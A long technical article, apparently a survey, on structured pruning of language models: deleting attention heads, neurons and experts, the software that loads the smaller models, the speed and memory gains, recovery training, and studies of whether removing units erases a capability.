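Deleting heads 0 and 1 of Muse Glimmer, both from the first group, leaves groups of 14 and 16 heads, but the formula divides the remaining 30 heads into two groups of 15. The original head 16, now at position 14, belongs to the second group but gets the first group's keys and values. All the matrices have valid shapes, so the model loads without an error, and only the comparison with the masked model reveals the mistake.

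Removing the same number of query heads from each group avoids this problem. One can also keep a few zeroed heads as filler so the groups stay equal, or write new attention code with an explicit list of groups.

### Layers of different width

Most configuration files have a single entry for the number of neurons in every layer. Methods such as FLAP remove more neurons from some layers than from others, so their masks do not fit this format. Zeroed neurons can also pad the smaller layers, but storing them loses much of the saving. If three layers of Muse Glimmer keep 12,000, 15,000 and 18,000 neurons, a file with one common width must store 18,000 for each. The mask removes an average of 4,968 neurons per layer, but the file shrinks by only 1,968 per layer.

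vLLM has a separate class for NVIDIA's Nemotron models, whose layers differ in size. For each layer, the configuration contains a multiplier that determines the number of neurons and the number of query heads per key-value head. It can also tell the program to skip the layer's attention or MLP entirely.

In this class, all layers have the same residual stream width and the same number of query heads, but the number of key-value heads can vary. For example, a layer with 64 query heads can have 8 or 4 key-value heads. Deleting one of the 8 key-value heads along with its 8 query heads leaves 56 query heads, and this class cannot load the layer.

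The Transformers library supports at least one model family with the opposite arrangement. Laguna, from the company Poolside, has different numbers of query heads in different layers but the same key-value dimensions throughout, according to Overctrl's *release notes* (2026).

NVIDIA's *vllm_adapter* documentation describes a more general format from Hugging Face, which lists the layers that need their own settings and any parts to skip. vLLM's AnyModel reads this format, and the adapter converts NVIDIA's older configuration files into it.

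Without such support, a model with unequal layers needs its own code. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.llama_nemotron.llama_nemotron_bridge* documentation lists Llama-Nemotron models that come with custom code, which users have to allow to run when they load a model from Hugging Face. Changes to the Transformers library can stop custom code from loading. In October 2026, Hugging Face had to release a patch after this happened in vLLM, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

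When a model runs on several GPUs, each holding a slice of every matrix, programs often also require widths that divide evenly among the GPUs. Since version 5.21, also from October 2026, the Transformers library can split widths that don't divide evenly.

### Single dimensions of a head

Deleting individual dimensions inside a head is harder than deleting the whole head. Rotary position embeddings rotate the dimensions of queries and keys in pairs, so both dimensions in a pair must be deleted together, from the key head and from every query head that uses it.

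The pairs depend on how the file stores the weights. In one common layout, dimension 0 pairs with dimension 1, while in the other it pairs with dimension 64 if the head has 128 dimensions. The PermuteForRope operation in the Transformers library converts weights from the first layout to the second, so the list of dimensions to cut depends on whether the cut comes before or after the conversion.

Each pair rotates at its own speed, which standard code calculates from the head width. With the common formula $10{,}000^{-2j/d_h}$, where $j$ counts the pairs from zero, a head of width 8 has speeds of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Deleting the second pair should leave the others at 1, 0.01 and 0.001, but the formula gives 1, 0.046 and 0.002 for the new width of 6. The smaller model's code must therefore store the old speeds. It must also keep dividing attention scores by the old $\sqrt{d_h}$.

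Rotary position embeddings do not rotate value dimensions, so in principle one can remove a single value dimension by cutting a row of $W_V$ and the matching column of $W_O$ for each query head in the group. However, much attention code uses the same width for queries, keys and values. Model Optimizer, NVIDIA's library for compressing models, can reduce the number of attention heads and query groups, but it lists head width as an option only for Mamba layers, which process sequences without attention.

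### Experts

Deleting an expert means removing all its matrices and its row in the router. If a layer has 128 experts and eight are deleted, the router shrinks from 128 × $d$ to 120 × $d$. The remaining rows have to stay in the same order as their experts, because rows are matched to experts only by position. The number of experts in the configuration file also has to be updated, and it can't fall below the number that the model uses per token.

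Some routers have additional parameters for each expert. Laguna's router, as Overctrl describes, adds a learned bias to each expert's score, so deleting an expert also requires deleting its bias.

The rule for deleting neurons inside experts is similar to the rule for ordinary layers. Software often stores all the experts of a layer in one three-dimensional array, which requires them to have the same width. In that case, one can delete different neurons from each expert but must delete the same number from all of them.

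### Finding masks that can be cut

A mask is only useful for deletion if some program can run the smaller model it describes. The simplest approach is to decide in advance how many units each layer will keep, then delete the least important ones. Xin, Tang and colleagues (2022) did this with RoBERTa in *Building an Efficiency Pipeline*. To rank the heads and neurons, they ran the model on a set of examples and added up the gradients for each one. They then cut each layer from 12 heads to 8 and from 3,072 neurons to 1,536, and trained the smaller model to imitate the original.

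**Trained masks** can follow the same rules. If parts have to go together, they share one mask. For a group of query heads with a shared mask $m_g$, the gradient is the sum over the heads,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_g} = \sum_{h \in \text{group } g} \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h},$$

so a single valuable head can keep its whole group. To make a layer keep exactly $N$ neurons, one can add a penalty to the loss that depends on how far the sum of the masks is from $N$:

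$$\lambda\Big(\sum_i m_i - N\Big) + \mu\Big(\sum_i m_i - N\Big)^2 .$$

Training then adjusts $\lambda$ and $\mu$ along with the masks, strengthening the penalty while the number of units kept differs from the target. Sheared LLaMA uses such penalties to reach a chosen shape. The masks must end at 0 or 1, since a layer with twice as many half-open masks would satisfy the same formula. A single penalty for the whole model would be easier to satisfy, but it could leave each layer with a different width.

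**Interactions between neurons.** *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning* also fixes the number of units to remove from each layer, but takes into account that two neurons can do more or less damage together than separately. For neurons $i$ and $j$, it calculates

$$Q_{ij} = \big(W_{\text{down}}[:,i] \cdot W_{\text{down}}[:,j]\big)\; \mathbb{E}[a_i a_j] .$$

The squared error from removing a set of neurons is the sum of $Q_{ij}$ over all $i$ and $j$ in the set, which counts each pair twice. Suppose neurons A, B and C have individual errors of 1, 1.1 and 1.5, with $Q_{AB} = 0.9$ and $Q_{AC} = -0.8$. If two neurons must be removed, a method that uses only individual errors would remove A and B, for a total error of $1 + 1.1 + 1.8 = 3.9$. Removing A and C gives $1 + 1.5 - 1.6 = 0.9$, because their errors mostly cancel.

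Checking every possible set would take too long, so the method removes one neuron at a time and, after each removal, updates the penalty for removing each of the others. In the example, it removes A first, which raises B's penalty to 2.9 and lowers C's to $-0.1$, and then removes C. For heads, it sums $Q_{ij}$ over all dimensions of each head. When queries are grouped and the budget is set in key-value heads, the same sum could cover whole groups.

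The matrix $Q$ covers only one layer, so it can't be used to detect a backup unit in a later layer. The method assigns each layer its own budget, based on how sensitive the model's output is to changes in that layer. Deleting the masked units therefore requires software that supports layers of different sizes.

**Adjusting the remaining weights.** Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026), in *Prune, Update and Trim*, remove the same number of neurons from every MLP and then recalculate the outgoing weights of those that stay. If $a_t$ is the vector of activations at token $t$, the new weights with the smallest squared error are

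$$\hat W_{\text{down}} = W_{\text{down}}\,C_{:,\mathcal{K}}\,\big(C_{\mathcal{K},\mathcal{K}}\big)^{-1}, \qquad C = \sum_t a_t a_t^{\top} .$$

If one neuron's activation is always half of another's, for instance, the method can delete the first neuron without any loss by adding half of each of its outgoing weights to the second neuron's corresponding weight. It works through the layers in order, so that each layer's update takes the earlier deletions into account.

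After such an update, the smaller model no longer matches the masked original model, so the comparison in step 7 requires copying the new columns into the masked model as well.

For attention, the method tests removing each group, made up of a key-value head and its query heads, and measures the perplexity. It removes several of the least important groups, then measures the rest again. A formula that divides the cuts between attention and MLPs determines how many groups to remove. For Llama-3.1-8B at 50% sparsity, where half the weights are removed, this gives 40 of 256 groups. The removed groups can come from any layer, so layers can end up with different numbers of query heads, which vLLM's class for Nemotron models does not allow.

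Pruning Qwen3-32B to 50% sparsity raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.6 to 15.2. 2SSP, an earlier method that removes whole attention layers and does not update the weights, reached 19.4. On Llama-3.1-8B, 2SSP did better, with 34.8 compared with 39.3. At 95% sparsity, which Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues conclude is possible, Llama's perplexity was 1,696, far too high for practical use.

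### Tools for masking and deletion

**Hugging Face Transformers** no longer supports head masking or head pruning. The *Transformers v5 release notes* explain that only a few old models supported these features and recommend version 4 to anyone who needs them. The documentation for version 5.10 still included `prune_linear_layer`, which takes a list of rows or columns to keep and returns a smaller layer. The user has to find the matching slices in the other matrices and update the configuration.

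PyTorch's standard pruning module only masks weights. According to *Source code for torch.nn.utils.prune*, it stores the mask next to the original weights and multiplies the two, so no matrix shrinks. A separate experimental PyTorch tool does remove rows. Its functions for linear and convolutional layers are in *prune_functions.py*, including the code that passes leftover constants to the next layer. The tool works on layers rather than attention heads, so the user has to apply the rules for heads and groups.

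Torch-Pruning, an independent library, builds a graph of how the layers of a PyTorch model depend on each other, then slices the matching weights out together. LLM-Pruner, a method from 2023, uses the same kind of graph to find weights that must be removed together.

**NVIDIA Model Optimizer** comes closest to automating the whole procedure. Its Minitron method ranks units by the size of their activations. According to NVIDIA, it can reduce the stream width and the numbers of neurons, heads and layers, as well as the number and width of experts in mixture-of-experts models. Users can set the new sizes directly. One NVIDIA example reduces Qwen3-8B to about 6 billion weights by setting the stream width to 3,584 and the number of neurons per layer to 9,216. NVIDIA adds that the smaller model must then be trained on the original's outputs to recover its performance.

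Alternatively, the user sets a target number of weights and the program searches for suitable sizes. By default, it removes at most 40% of any width and 20% of the layers, then scores the ten best candidates on 5% of the MMLU questions, according to NVIDIA. It varies sizes in steps, by default 256 for the stream width, 512 for neurons and 8 for experts, partly because GPUs handle some matrix sizes more efficiently. NVIDIA reports that reducing Qwen3-8B to 6 billion weights took about two hours on eight GPUs in one test.

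Minitron uses one set of sizes for the whole model, which avoids the loading problems described above. Puzzletron, Model Optimizer's other method for language models, can give each layer its own sizes. Its models need vLLM's AnyModel or similar code to run.

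## How much speed and memory does deletion save?

Deleting neurons or heads reduces a model's memory use by the size of their weights, while masking them saves neither memory nor time. Deleting key-value heads also reduces the memory needed to process each text. The gain in speed is usually smaller than the saving in memory. In one experiment, deleting a quarter of a 7-billion-parameter model's neurons made it run 13% faster. Some deletions slow a model down because they leave matrices of sizes that GPUs handle inefficiently.

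### Why masking saves nothing

As in the toy example, a masked model still stores all its weights and multiplies by them, including the zeros. GPUs use general matrix routines that do not check for zeros, so masking half of a layer's neurons does not make the layer faster. A head masked at its output slice still computes a key and a value for every token. The model stores these in its key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. Zeroing the key and value weights fills the cache with zeros but does not shrink it.

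Unstructured pruning, which sets scattered weights to zero, also saves little or no time or memory. In a comparison by Xia and colleagues, a version of BERT with 9 million of its 85 million weights left ran no faster than the original. *NIRVANA* (2025) reports results from training pruned models further on a V100, an older data-centre GPU. Unstructured pruning left training time and memory use nearly unchanged, while structured pruning made training 1.3 times as fast and cut memory use by 19.2%.

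Special software can store only the nonzero weights, but it must also store their positions. If each position takes 16 bits, as each weight does, more than half the matrix must be zeros before this saves memory. *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with scattered zeros were slower and used more memory than the originals, on both a GPU and a CPU. Some GPUs can skip zeros if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but masking whole units does not normally produce this pattern. Even then, *Beyond FLOPs* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured speedups of only 1.08 to 1.14 times with half the weights at zero.

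### The arithmetic for Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, a stream width of 4,096 and 14,336 neurons per layer. Each layer has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, all with a width of 128. A neuron has $3 \times 4{,}096 = 12{,}288$ weights. A group of four query heads with its key-value head has

$$\underbrace{4 \cdot 2 \cdot 128 \cdot 4{,}096}_{\text{queries and output slices}} + \underbrace{2 \cdot 128 \cdot 4{,}096}_{\text{key and value}} = 5{,}242{,}880$$

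weights, as many as 427 neurons. With these sizes, the gate and up matrices hold 53.8% of a layer's weights, which agrees with the share of operations that Hu and colleagues give for them.

The whole model has 8.03 billion weights. About 1.05 billion of these are in the two matrices that turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into scores, and deleting neurons or heads does not shrink them. For each token, the cache holds one key and one value per key-value head and layer:

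$$2 \cdot 8 \cdot 128 \cdot 32 = 65{,}536 \text{ numbers} = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}.$$

The table assumes 16-bit numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the longest that the model supports.

| Deleted from every layer | Share of all weights | Memory for weights | Memory for cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 16.1 GB | 17.2 GB |
| A quarter of the neurons | 17.5% | 13.2 GB | 17.2 GB |
| One query head from each group | 3.3% | 15.5 GB | 17.2 GB |
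| Two of the eight head groups | 4.2% | 15.4 GB | 12.9 GB |

Deleting the two groups removes a quarter of the cache, but deleting the same number of query heads spread over all groups doesn't shrink it. Deleting a quarter of the neurons saves more memory than deleting a quarter of the groups if the cache holds fewer than 65,536 tokens, and less if it holds more. The tokens can belong to one long text or to many short ones that the model processes at the same time.

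### Operations and memory traffic

Each weight in a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per token, except in the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, where the model only looks up one row. That makes about 15.0 billion operations per token. Deleting a quarter of the neurons saves 2.8 billion of them, or 18.8%. If the time fell by the same share, the model would be $1/(1 - 0.188) = 1.23$ times as fast.

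Attention takes additional operations, and their number grows with the length of the text. For each visible token, comparing it with the current token and adding its value takes 524,288 operations across all heads and layers. At the 32,768th token, this adds 17.2 billion operations, which brings the total to 32.2 billion. Deleting a quarter of the head groups then saves 5.0 billion operations, more than the 2.8 billion saved by deleting a quarter of the neurons.

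Operation counts are most useful for prompts, because a GPU can work on many prompt tokens at once. The model generates text one token at a time, and during generation the GPU usually spends more time loading numbers from memory than calculating with them. For each new token, it loads about 15 GB of weights and the whole cache. Texts generated together in a batch share the loaded weights, but each has its own cache.

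The best units to delete depend on the batch. For a single short text, deleting a quarter of the neurons reduces memory traffic by almost 19%, compared with about 4% for a quarter of the groups. For 64 texts of 8,192 tokens each, the caches take up 68.7 GB, and deleting a quarter of the groups reduces traffic by 21%, compared with 3% for a quarter of the neurons.

### Early measurements

Structured pruning first produced large speedups in BERT models trained for a single task. The table shows Xia and colleagues' results on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. They measured speed on a V100 GPU. *ZipLM* (Kurtic, Frantar and Alistarh, 2023), which copied their setup, gives the batch size as 128. Block pruning, a 2021 method, removes rectangular blocks of weights.

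| Model | Weights | Speedup | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85 million | 1.0× | 84.8% |
| Block pruning | 25 million | 2.7× | 83.7% |
| CoFi | 26 million | 2.7× | 84.9% |
| CoFi, pruned further | 4.4 million | 12.1× | 80.6% |

CoFi's layer masks help explain the 12-fold speedup. Removing heads alone achieves much less; the CoFi paper cites a speedup of 1.4 times for a model with one head left in each layer. That is about what you would expect if running time were proportional to the number of weights. Attention accounts for a third of the weights in BERT's layers, so removing 11 of 12 heads removes 31% of the layers' weights, and $1/(1-0.31) \approx 1.4$.

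In 2022, Kwon, Kim and colleagues, in *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers*, pruned BERT-base and the smaller DistilBERT without retraining, while allowing accuracy to fall by at most 1%. They report up to 2.0 times fewer operations for DistilBERT and up to 1.56 times lower latency (the time to process a batch) for BERT-base. BERT-base kept 60 to 70% of its operations, which would suggest a speedup of 1.4 to 1.7 times. On a V100 GPU, its average speedup was 1.34 times with a batch size of 32 and 1.47 times with a batch size of 256, and the best speedup at the larger size was 1.56 times.

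Larger batches help because small layers do not keep a GPU busy. Kwon and colleagues approximate the latency of a layer with $n$ remaining heads or neurons as

$$\mathrm{LAT}(n) = \begin{cases} 0 & n = 0 \\ c & 0 < n \le T \\ c + a\,(n - T) & n > T . \end{cases}$$

Once a layer shrinks below the threshold $T$, fixed overhead accounts for most of its running time, so deleting more units saves no time until the layer is empty and the model can skip it.

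Before pruning, ZipLM times an attention layer with every possible number of heads and an MLP at 43 different widths. It then uses these timings to search for the most accurate model that reaches a chosen speedup. On a V100 with a batch size of 128, it made BERT-base 5 times as fast at answering questions about a text and 15 times as fast at recognising duplicate questions, while keeping at least 99% of the original score on each task.

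The speedup for GPT-2, which generates text, was much smaller. Because its vocabulary is so large, the parts outside its layers take about 29% of the running time, so removing every layer would make the model only about 3.5 times as fast. Kurtic and colleagues removed 69% of the weights in GPT-2's layers and measured a speedup of 2.1 times at a batch size of 16. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 24.1 to 35.0. Vocabulary size limits the speedup much less in Llama-3.1-8B, where the matrix that scores possible next tokens holds only 7% of the weights that the model multiplies.

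### Measurements on current models

Hu and colleagues timed Llama-3.1-8B on an RTX Pro 6000 after removing equal shares of the heads and neurons, and averaged the speedups over several batch sizes and text lengths. Siam and colleagues deleted only neurons from Qwen2.5 models and generated one text at a time on an RTX A6000. The expected speedups in the table are calculated from the number of weights each model loads per token.

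| Model | Units deleted | Expected speedup | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% of heads and neurons | 1.30× | 1.27× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% of heads and neurons | 1.87× | 1.70× (generation), 1.77× (prompts) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% of neurons | 1.25× | 1.13× |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% of neurons | 1.40× | 1.19× |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26% of neurons | 1.24× | 1.06× |

The Llama results are close to the expected values, but the Qwen results are well below them, probably partly because the CPU needs time to start each operation on the GPU. Hu and colleagues kept this delay small by recording the sequence of operations in advance. In the Qwen experiment, the intact 1.5B model was only 29% faster than the 7B model, although it used a fifth of the memory, so most of the time per token cannot have depended on the number of weights. Memory use fell as expected. Removing a quarter of the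 7B model's neurons reduced it by 18%, from 14.26 to 11.69 GB.

Removing whole layers speeds up a model slightly more than removing the same share of heads and neurons, because it also removes each layer's fixed overhead. With 50% removed, Hu and colleagues measured speedups of about 1.9 times from removing layers, but accuracy fell by an average of 30%, compared with 26% from removing heads and neurons.

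**NVIDIA's pruned models.** A modest reduction can be useful if it lets a model fit on a cheaper GPU. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the weights of a 12-billion-parameter model took up 22.9 GiB, more than the 22 GiB of memory on an A10G GPU. NVIDIA removed 6 of 62 layers, reduced the stream width from 5,120 to 4,480 and cut the number of neurons per layer from 20,480 to 15,680. The resulting model has 9 billion parameters and can process texts of 128,000 tokens on that GPU. NVIDIA also reports 3 to 6 times the throughput (tokens per second) of Qwen3-8B, which is a different model, so this figure does not measure the effect of the deletion.

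Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues argue that pruning has to remove at least 90% of a model to be useful in practice. NVIDIA removed about a quarter in this example, which is a reason to doubt that claim.

*Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes a larger mixture-of-experts model, which NVIDIA reduced from 120.7 to 75.3 billion parameters. This cut memory by 38% but operations per token by only about 27%, because the number of parameters used per token fell from 12.8 to 9.3 billion.

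In *AutoCompress*, Liang, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2026) start from the speed and memory a user needs, then search for a model that meets those targets. Their method can delete experts, neurons, stream dimensions and whole layers. The models in the table process one request at a time on the first two GPUs and 128 at a time on the H100. All the smaller models met their targets when the team measured them.

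| Use | GPU | Original model | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game character | RTX 5070 | 1,147 ms, 8.76 GiB | 750 ms, 4.0 GiB |
| Coding assistant | RTX 5080 | 12.44 s, 23.67 GiB | 11.5 s, 13.96 GiB |
| Data centre | H100 | 4,922 tokens/s | 7,330 tokens/s |

Searching for a given number of parameters would have been less reliable for reaching a target speed. Liang and colleagues compared two models that each had 3.61 billion parameters and used 1.26 billion per token. On the RTX 5070, the narrower, deeper model had 35% higher latency. On the H100, two other models had the same throughput, although one had 2.2 times as many parameters as the other.

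### Awkward matrix sizes

Deletion can also make a model slower. In *Why Smaller Is Slower?*, Xin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) removed 15% of the weights of Llama-3-8B with LLM-Pruner, which cut only the MLPs in this test. On an A100, the original model processed a 1,024-token prompt in 99.6 ms, while the smaller model took 137.7 ms. About 17% of the smaller model's matrices had sizes poorly suited to the GPU. When the team chose better sizes with the same total number of weights, the time fell to 88.0 ms. Perplexity barely changed, from 9.88 to 9.87.

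Xin and colleagues trace the slowdown to several causes:

- The A100 multiplies 16-bit matrices in small blocks of fixed size, with sides of 8 or 16 numbers. If a matrix does not divide evenly into blocks, some of them are partly empty but take just as long.
- The GPU's cache memory delivers data in pieces of 32 bytes, or sixteen 16-bit numbers. Each row of $W_{\text{down}}$ has one number per neuron, so in a layer with 10,001 neurons most rows start in the middle of a piece.
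- NVIDIA's matrix library uses its fastest routine only if the sizes are multiples of 8. It has a slower one for other even numbers and another for odd numbers.
- PyTorch uses a fast attention routine only if the width of a head is a multiple of 8. Attention with a head width of 129 took about 90% longer than with 128.

The penalty is smaller when a model generates one text at a time, because loading the weights takes most of the time. For individual matrix multiplications in this setting, the penalty was about 4 to 12%.

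Multiples of 8 are the minimum, and larger multiples can be faster. GPUs divide a large multiplication into tiles, which are often 64 or 128 numbers wide, and compute many tiles at once. If a GPU can compute 100 tiles at once, any number from 101 to 200 takes two rounds. Deleting neurons then saves time only if it reduces the number of rounds. Hu and colleagues found this kind of uneven speedup when they shrank the output side of a matrix and processed long prompts.

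This is why Siam and colleagues keep the number of neurons divisible by 128. Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 neurons per layer, or 148 blocks of 128. To remove roughly 5% of them, they cut 8 blocks, which is 5.41%. Such rounding changes the amount removed only slightly. However, 128 is not a strict requirement. Hu and colleagues use multiples of 16, and NVIDIA's 9-billion-parameter model has 15,680 neurons, a multiple of 64 but not of 128. The number format also matters. With 8-bit numbers, matrix multiplications ran at 11% of the normal throughput when the shared dimension of the two matrices was not a multiple of 16.

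Deleting whole heads causes fewer problems of this kind. If each head is 128 wide, the matrix sizes stay multiples of 128 however many heads remain. But the number of heads can affect speed when several processors divide them up. *Parallelism-Aligned Pruning and Round-Aware Context Reuse for On-Device Multimodal Agents* (2026) tests this on seven cores of a chip for small devices. The original model generated 62.3 tokens per second. A pruned model whose head counts were divisible by seven generated 77.1, and a pruned model of the same size without this property generated only 62.9.

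### The cost of recovery training

Deleting the units takes little computation compared with the recovery training that follows. NVIDIA used distillation, which trains the pruned model on the original's outputs. Recovery training for the base version of its 9-billion-parameter model used about 480 billion tokens: 120 billion after removing layers, 360 billion after reducing the widths and 2.5 billion with very long texts. That is 2.4% of the 20 trillion tokens used to train the original model, so pruning may have taken much less computation than training a new model of the same quality.

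The training still takes a lot of computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight and token, and running the original model alongside takes two. For NVIDIA's model, the total is about $3.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The smaller model saves about 6 billion operations per token, so it would have to process around 6 trillion tokens to save as many operations as the training used. This leaves out the benefit of running on a cheaper GPU, which was NVIDIA's reason for the deletion.

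Smaller experiments use far less training and recover less accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained their pruned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on about 164 million tokens using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The model without a quarter of its heads and neurons still had an average accuracy loss of 12.6% afterward. Siam and colleagues used LoRA for two passes over about 7,000 programming examples. Removing a quarter of the neurons from the 7B programming model had lowered its HumanEval score from 85.4% to 59.8%, and this training raised it to 78.0%.

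*ShortOPD* (2026) trains pruned models on text they generate themselves, with the original model as the teacher. After only 710 training steps, models with reduced widths, some of which had also lost layers, recovered 69 to 78% of the original's average score on tasks that require writing an answer.

Finding the right sizes can also require training. Liang and colleagues used 2.9 to 4.2 billion tokens for each search before recovery training began.

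### Testing and maintenance

Recovery training changes the weights, so tests of the masked model no longer apply to the smaller one, which needs testing after each round of training. NVIDIA's reasoning model went through several rounds of distillation and reinforcement learning. One round improved its use of tools but lowered its score on a general knowledge test, and more distillation reversed the loss. A later round improved its answers by human standards but lowered other scores.

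Speed tests should time complete answers, because tokens per second can be misleading. When Siam and colleagues deleted a quarter of the neurons from the 7B mathematics model, 46% of its answers ended in endless repetition, compared with 0.5% for the original. After recovery training, 6% still did. A model that generates tokens 13% faster can take longer overall if it does not stop after the answer.

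If a model's shape requires custom loading code, someone also has to maintain that code. The best sizes can differ between GPUs and PyTorch versions, so Xin and colleagues time the candidate sizes on the machine that will run the model. Liang and colleagues got a different model for each of their three GPUs, and each model needed its own recovery training.

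## Does removing neurons or heads remove a capability?

Removing a small share of a model's neurons or heads can ruin its performance on one kind of task while barely affecting most others. This shows that the model relied on those units for the task, but not that they contained the whole skill. The removed units often contributed to other skills too, and the remaining ones may retain enough of the lost skill for a little training to restore it.

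### Choosing neurons by comparing two datasets

In 2024, Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove the ability to predict program code from language models. Their method needs a forget set, which represents the skill to remove, and a retain set, which represents what the model should keep. In the main experiment, the forget set was code from GitHub, and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, without its GitHub portion.

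The method measures how important neuron $i$ is to a dataset $D$ by its average absolute activation over about 100,000 tokens, then divides one average by the other:

$$I(D, i) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D} |a_i(t)|, \qquad \text{Score}_i = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, i)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, i) + \epsilon} .$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.4 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 4. A second neuron that averages 2.0 and 1.0 scores about 2, so it is removed later, although it is five times as active on code as the first. The score also ignores the outgoing weights, so a neuron with almost no effect on the residual stream can rank first.

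Pochinkov and Schoots removed the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores in the damaged model, and repeated this until no neurons were left. Recalculating accounts for neurons that compensate for those already removed. When they instead ranked all of OPT-1.3B's neurons once, the early results were about as good, but accuracy on code started to rise again as they removed more.

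Neurons were removed by zeroing all of their weights and their biases. In attention layers, mostly single dimensions of a head's result were removed, by zeroing the matching row of $W_V$, its bias and the matching column of $W_O$.

The removal hurt the targeted capability most, but it also did considerable damage elsewhere. In OPT-6.7B, when next-token accuracy on code fell by about 35%, accuracy on general text fell by 5%, and when accuracy on code fell by 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. The table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, between the drop on code and the drop on general text at any of the 50 steps.

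| Removed | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention dimensions | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

Removing whole heads was less selective than removing attention dimensions or neurons. When scoring excluded the 50 most common tokens and counted a token as correct if it was among the model's top ten predictions, the largest gap for OPT-1.3B was 15.1 points with heads, 37.6 with attention dimensions and 65.6 with neurons.

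Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout makes neurons more specialised, since OPT and Galactica had dropout in their MLPs during training and Pythia had none. But the models also differ in their training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout. The choice of skills also mattered, as Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text.

**Toxic comments.** A second experiment used online comments rated as toxic for the forget set and civil ones for the retain set. Each model then wrote 1,000 comments from a single prompt, and a classifier counted the toxic ones. In GPT-2 Large, removing 6.5% of the attention dimensions reduced the toxic share from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama-2-7B, removing 0.5% of the neurons and 0.5% of the attention dimensions reduced the toxic share from 1.5% to zero, while MMLU accuracy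 fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. But 1.5% is only about 15 comments, so the Llama result is weak evidence.

A second step of the same size reduced Llama-2-7B's MMLU score to zero and raised its perplexity above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots attribute this to a few "critical neurons", which may have very large activations that affect the normalisation.

They did not test how much training would restore a removed skill, because of the cost. They suggested that removing neurons is more likely to eradicate a behaviour than methods that only suppress it, but they measured the models only immediately after the removal, so their experiments cannot show whether this is true.

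### Later searches for specialised units

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) applied a similar score to Mistral 7B and removed neurons until accuracy on one type of text had fallen by 20%. Related subjects often declined together. For example, removing the neurons for biomedical papers also lowered scores on questions about anatomy and clinical knowledge. Other effects made less sense. Removing the neurons for philosophy papers harmed predictions of European Parliament proceedings more than removing the neurons selected for those proceedings did, and removing the neurons for code raised the score in abstract algebra to 118% of its original value.

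The team also selected neurons in an untrained copy of the model with random weights. The overlaps between subjects resembled those in the trained model, though there were large shifts. Some of the apparent specialisation must therefore come from the texts and the architecture, so a difference in activity is not enough to show that a neuron has learned a skill.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, estimated each neuron's effect on the answer instead. They wrote pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as $86 + 15$ and $86 + 16$, and calculated

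$$\text{attribution}_i = (a_i - a_i')\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i},$$

where $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are the neuron's activations on the two questions and $M$ measures the model's preference for the right answer. For each of 46 tasks, they took the 0.1% of neurons with the largest effect and replaced their activations with those from the alternative question.

In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, masking the top neurons for one task reduced accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by an average of 25.9 points, compared with 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The domains were language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Replacing the activations with zero or with their averages gave similar results. The larger drop within the same domain is good evidence that specialised neurons exist, but average accuracy started above 80% in every domain, so the models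 kept much of their ability in each. The top neurons for two tasks in the same domain also overlapped by only 12.9% on average. A list of neurons based on one dangerous task could therefore miss most of the neurons that matter for a related one.

**Attention heads** can be highly specialised too. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off random sets of heads, usually 100 to 200 times, and fitted a linear model to explain the changes in accuracy using as few heads as possible. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the top five heads for math lowered the score on GSM8K by 40.6 points and the average of four general tests by only 1.0. In Qwen2.5-7B, the GSM8K score fell by 60.5 points.

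These heads were much more selective than the ones that Pochinkov and Schoots removed. This may be because Bair and colleagues chose heads by their effect on accuracy rather than by their activity, but the models and tasks also differed.

Two of Llama's five heads caused most of the damage. Earlier research had found that, in a sum, one of these heads tends to attend to the first number and the other to the second. A model that cannot read the numbers will fail at arithmetic even if the parts that do the calculation are intact. In preliminary tests, Bair and colleagues kept the task's heads and removed most of the others. The models performed poorly, so the heads are necessary for the task but not sufficient.

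Some heads affect almost every task. Zeroing one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 81 points in math, 63 in programming and 38 on the general tests. Bair and colleagues filtered out such heads before looking for specialised ones. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that the neurons left after excluding those common to many tasks mostly affected their own task.

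Units shared between tasks can also lower performance on one of them. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) found that removing a few heads can significantly improve performance on a task. The paper proves that this is possible even when training has reached the best joint result for two tasks, because removing a head can help one task while harming the other.

### Skills spread over many neurons

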